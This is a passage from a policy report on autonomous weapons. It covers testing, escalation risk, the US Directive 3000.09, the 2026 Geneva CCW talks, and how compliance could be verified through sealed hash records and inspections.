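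Armies could measure the checkers' detection rate on a test range by secretly sending some unarmed munitions at the wrong vehicles, then recording how many of these errors the checkers report and how quickly. Repeating the exercise with jamming, smoke and a false map would show which conditions affect detection most.

The main drawback of staging is military. An enemy can shoot down ten munitions more easily than 100 that arrive together, and a tank column may leave while analysts study the first strikes. A ship under missile attack cannot stage its defence. The method therefore suits a long campaign against scattered targets and the first days after a software update, when an army knows least about the new version.

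### When a wrong strike starts a crisis

Grounding the fleet may not resolve the incident if the mistaken strike hit another state's forces. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists one possible failure as a "flash war", in which autonomous systems interact in ways nobody intended. It argues that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning a change in one part affects the next with no slack in between. The Chernobyl nuclear accident and the loss of two space shuttles happened despite careful design, training and backup systems.

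Fast exchanges of attacks leave leaders little time to intervene. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) cites a 2004 warning by Jürgen Altmann that autonomous weapons would create "strong pressures for fast attack if both opponents have got them". Suppose two countries' weapons respond to each other's attacks every ten seconds, and their leaders need 30 minutes to reach one another. The weapons could make 180 attacks before the leaders first spoke.

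Waiting times and small batches restore some time for people to intervene. If each side's weapons could respond to an attack only once before needing a person's approval to strike again, the exchange would pause after a few strikes. But if the attack is real, the side that pauses may lose weapons it could have used, and neither side can be sure that the other has the same rule.

After a mistaken attack, the government responsible also has to convince the other government that it was a mistake. When Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American jets in March 2026, the two countries were partners, so neither had much reason to suspect a deliberate attack, but a rival in a crisis would have good reason to suspect one. Records of the weapon's permission state and software version might help to explain the error, although a rival could suspect forgery. Grounding every weapon of that type would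 probably be more convincing, because the other side could see that the attacks had stopped.

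## What the rules require and how outsiders could check

A rival government is more likely to believe that a wrong strike was a mistake if it knows what rules the weapon's makers and users had to follow and can check that they followed them. The United States has published its own detailed rules. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and the states discussing one in Geneva have not agreed on any outside inspection.

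### What the American directive demands

Directive 3000.09, or the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) reports that experts read it as permission, because it refines the review of such weapons without forbidding anyone to develop or deploy them. Its main duties are:

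| Duty | What it concerns | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Bounds or override | Which level is appropriate, and when |
| Test the weapon realistically, against an enemy who adapts | Reliability | The maximum failure rate |
| Complete attacks within the time and area the commander intended | Bounds | How long and how large |
| Otherwise end the attack or ask the operator | Bounds, override and recovery | What the weapon needs before it may try again |
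| Show operators the weapon's status and how to switch functions off | Override | How much time operators get |
| Prove that engineers can quickly reprogramme it to correct unintended behaviour | Recovery | How quickly |
| Monitor it in service and retest it after changes | Reliability and recovery | How much retesting is enough |
| Pass a senior review | All four | Whether outsiders learn the result |

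The directive assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but the department does not seem to have published any, and its test manual has none. The directive does not require a supervisor who can stop each attack. The department's AI principles, which it applies to weapons, do call for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

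The senior review requires a service to get approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The loitering munition would need both approvals even if the service added a second mode in which an operator picks each target, because the review covers weapons that have both modes.

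Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. A new system like Patriot would probably be exempt, even though an automatic mode of this kind contributed to the shootdowns of 2003. It would still have to be tested.

The directive calls for weapons that engineers can reprogramme quickly, but it also requires a new senior review if changes to the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures take a weapon "outside the scope" of its approval. If the officials approved the munition for armoured vehicles in open desert, weekly retraining on new enemy tanks might stay within that scope, but adding vans to the target list probably would not. A wider original approval means fewer updates need a new review, so a service has a reason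 to ask for a wide one. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The president's June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise its directive. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a revised version by early December, so the January 2023 version appears to be still in force.

### How practice compares

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the senior review has been used. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, which knew of no weapon that had gone through the review in the seven years since the directive was first issued. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. The lack of known reviews could mean that the services had built nothing that needed review, that they had classified their weapons as semi-autonomous,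 or that the reviews were secret. In December 2024, Congress passed a defence law that requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The department's priorities have also moved towards speed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, describes the January 2026 AI strategy as calling for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing, with new development timelines. The strategy also changed the meaning of "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to safe and trustworthy systems, to include using models without usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. None of this repeals the directive, but showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 took about six months of test flights in the earlier example, and a programme with a tight deadline may not have that long for each set of conditions.

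The audit found that the office in charge of Responsible AI had supported the work since 2022 but had problems with collaboration and staffing. GAO recommended that it specify who does what in its forum for resolving Responsible AI issues and how often the forum meets. These are basic matters for a department that reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. The audit covers AI across the department, including target recognition and AI agents, so it is only indirect evidence about compliance with the weapons directive.

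Reorganisation has also left fewer offices independent of one another. In August 2025, the department moved its chief AI office, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under the under secretary for research and engineering. That official already oversees developmental testing and helps decide which autonomous weapons enter development. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is still separate, and under the directive it judges whether the weapons it oversees have met realistic test standards. In May 2025, Secretary Hegseth ordered that office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, on the grounds that some of its work was redundant. If that work really was redundant, testing may not suffer, but the office will have fewer people per weapon if the number of autonomous weapons grows.

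Hegseth intends it to grow. On 30 September 2026, he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a memo of 30 November that sets these dates:

- by 31 December, talks with Congress about powers to buy equipment and act much as a military service does
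- by 7 January 2027, the nomination of a commander
- by 1 October 2027, an initial ability to operate.

A new command like this needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if no legislation comes. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing. Many of the command's drones will presumably be remotely piloted, so the senior review would not apply to them. The directive leaves a gap for the rest, because it makes the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing, testing and submitting weapons for review, while other combatant commands are mainly responsible for using weapons as approved. A command that both buys and uses autonomous weapons would need both sets of duties, which a revised directive could assign.

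### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met for 30 days in total to draft elements of an agreement, without settling whether it would be legally binding. The last complete public draft before the final negotiations was the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December (the initials stand for the group and for lethal autonomous weapon systems). It included these provisions:

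- a prohibition on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires
- limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks
- a restriction on weapons changing their own mission parameters, including by learning during a mission
- timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction
- legal reviews, testing, and internal investigation of incidents that may have broken the law.

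The draft's limits resemble those the Red Cross wants, but they have no figures and are mostly worded as things states "should" do. Because of the words "and/or", a munition that nobody can recall would meet that provision if it destroyed itself after half an hour. Unlike the 1996 mine rules, which belong to the same convention, the draft sets no maximum failure rate. According to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament meetings, some participants complained in January 2026 that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing from the draft.

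The experts adopted a final report on 4 September after further changes. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. France listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on weapons changing their own parameters, and the technical features of tests. The United States said the group had run out of time to agree on when and how to review modifications. States therefore left open how much of the old evidence still counts after an update, which is one of the most important questions for reliability.

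The review conference, which was supposed to decide what to do next, ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and that states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

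### Bans, limits or no new law

Panama asked for a protocol that would ban some fully autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, though some press reports describe the treaty's supporters simply as wanting a ban. Panama led the effort with Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand. The seven states wanted to finish negotiating within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

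Other governments were more flexible. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept a mix of binding and non-binding parts. France could support negotiations but would also accept another mandate that everyone could join. India wanted more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology or ignoring states' different security situations. China supported developing rules within the convention and called for a mandate acceptable to all.

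The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Turkey opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Russia argued that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, that nobody has given convincing reasons for extra restrictions, and that these weapons can reduce the harm war does. It accepts human control but wants each state to choose the methods.

Russia is right that existing law applies, as the December draft affirms. But existing law does not specify how often a weapon may make mistakes or how much control a person must have, so two armies could field very different weapons and both claim to comply. Austria warned of this when it called for legal clarity instead of many national interpretations. A treaty modelled on the December draft would solve only part of the problem, since states could also disagree about what "context-appropriate" control means. Numerical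 limits on area, duration and number of attacks would help more but be much harder to negotiate.

The treaty's supporters could negotiate among themselves outside the convention, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. That would remove the veto, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, and South Korea warned that moving to other forums would split the effort. Whether moving is worse than waiting depends on the treaty's purpose. A treaty without the main military powers might discourage its members from buying or hosting these weapons, but it would do little for a government worried about a Russian or American munition.

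### Why compliance is hard to see

Arms-control inspectors can count missiles, but the difference between a semi-autonomous munition and an autonomous one may be a single setting. That setting determines whether the munition circles until an operator approves the target or attacks by itself. The camera, warhead, radio and wreckage are identical in both cases.

Watching an attack may not show whether a person or the drone selected the target either. If a drone keeps flying at a tank after jamming has cut its radio link, the drone may have selected the tank itself, or a pilot may have locked it on to the tank a few seconds earlier. This is one reason it is unclear whether people approved each of Ukraine's reported 10,000 Hornet strikes.

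Software can also change overnight. Inspectors could examine every munition in a warehouse on Monday and find that each requires approval, and the army could load a different version on Tuesday. The change might even be legitimate if the army retrains its software every week.

The definitions also make checking difficult. The American directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is "intended to only engage" targets an operator has selected, but inspectors cannot observe intentions. According to a United Nations transcript of the experts' last day, the chair explained that their definition depends on what a weapon is capable of, whatever its designers intended. This is a better test for an inspector, but it is unclear whether a munition is "capable" of attacking alone if changing one setting would let it. Counting such munitions may bring a large share of modern guided drones under the definition,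 while excluding them would mean a state could comply in peacetime and change the setting just before a war.

Much of the information that would demonstrate compliance would also help an enemy. Someone who has the recognition software can use it to find a disguise that works. Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. The December draft provided only for a voluntary exchange of practices on legal reviews, subject to limits for national security and commercial secrecy.

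### Sealed records of each attack

In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way for states to prove that people had controlled an attack without publishing military secrets at the time. Applied to the loitering munition, it would work roughly like this:

1. A recorder saves what the operator saw, what the operator did and when.
2. A computer calculates a "hash" of the file, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel.
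3. The army keeps the file and sends only the hash to an international body.
4. If someone later disputes the attack, the army hands over the file, and the body checks that it still produces the same hash.

The hash reveals nothing about the file's contents, and making a different file with the same hash is practically impossible, so the army cannot rewrite the record after learning that the supposed tank was a bus. The records would also show how long each operator looked at the picture, so investigators could check whether operators followed a rule such as ARI's five-second minimum.

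The body would not need to open every file. If a share f of the recorded attacks lacked proper approval, and it opened m files at random:

Chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − f)^m

If one attack in ten lacked approval, checking 29 files would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such attack. If one in 100 did, the same chance would require checking 299 files. The calculation is the same as for test sorties.

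This calculation assumes that the army records its unapproved attacks, which it might not do. The body could compare the number of records with the number of munitions used, but many munitions never attack anything. If jamming brought down 31 per cent, as in Jajcay's sorties, 3,100 of 10,000 launches would leave no record of an attack even if the army recorded every attack, so it could hide hundreds of unapproved attacks among them. Investigators would be more likely to detect this if the army also had to deposit a record of each launch, with the munition's serial number. They could then check whether wreckage at the site of a strike came from a munition that the army had listed as jammed.

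A hash also proves only that nobody has changed the file since the army deposited the hash. The army could have faked the record beforehand, for example with a program that presses the "approve" button automatically. Requiring the hash within seconds would leave less time to invent a record, but it could reveal the timing of an operation and would fail when communications are down. Allowing a day would avoid both problems but leave more time for forgery. Even a genuine record cannot show whether the person who approved the attack thought about it.

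Sealed records suit weapons that need approval. For a munition that searches by itself, they could show who set the area and time limit and whether the munition stayed within them, if it could send its data before exploding. Sealed records also can't show what a weapon could do later. An army might require approval throughout a small war, deposit perfect records, and then switch the requirement off in a larger one.

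### Inspections

Inspectors could look for that ability before a war. What they could establish depends on whether the limit is in the hardware or the software:

| What a state promises | What inspectors could do | How the state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The munition has one warhead and ten minutes of fuel | Open it and measure the tank | Build a longer-range version elsewhere |
| It carries only approved software | Compare the software's hash with a deposited one | Load another version after the visit |
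| It holds fire without approval | Cut the radio link and show it a dummy tank | Change the setting after the visit |
| An operator can stop an attack | Order an abort during a test dive | Give each operator too many munitions in war |

The hardware limits are the easiest to verify, because a software update cannot change physical features such as the size of a fuel tank. A treaty that limited range, endurance and the number of warheads would therefore be easier to enforce than one that required human approval. But it would also restrict remotely piloted drones with the same hardware, and armies that value long-range munitions would resist it.

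Checking software hashes is less intrusive than reading source code because a hash shows only whether two versions are the same. A matching hash does not show that the approved version works well, so inspectors would have to test that version themselves or trust the state's tests. They would also need their own way to read the munition's memory, because unapproved software could be written to report the approved version's hash.

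Random selection would make demonstrations harder to stage. If a state had secretly installed autonomous software in one munition in ten, inspectors who chose 20 at random would have about an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one that had it. But a careful state would install the software in none of its munitions and keep a copy ready to load later. Inspections might still be worthwhile, because troops who have never trained with an autonomous mode will use it less well, and large-scale training is harder to hide than a copy of the software.

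Domestic auditors with security clearances could do some of this sooner. The directive already requires officials to document why a weapon is exempt from senior review, so there should be records for GAO or a congressional committee to examine. These auditors could publish how many weapons the Pentagon reviewed, rejected, exempted and waived each year, and how many had a software update after approval, without naming the weapons. A rival would have little reason to trust those figures, but allies buying the same weapons could ask to see the underlying records.
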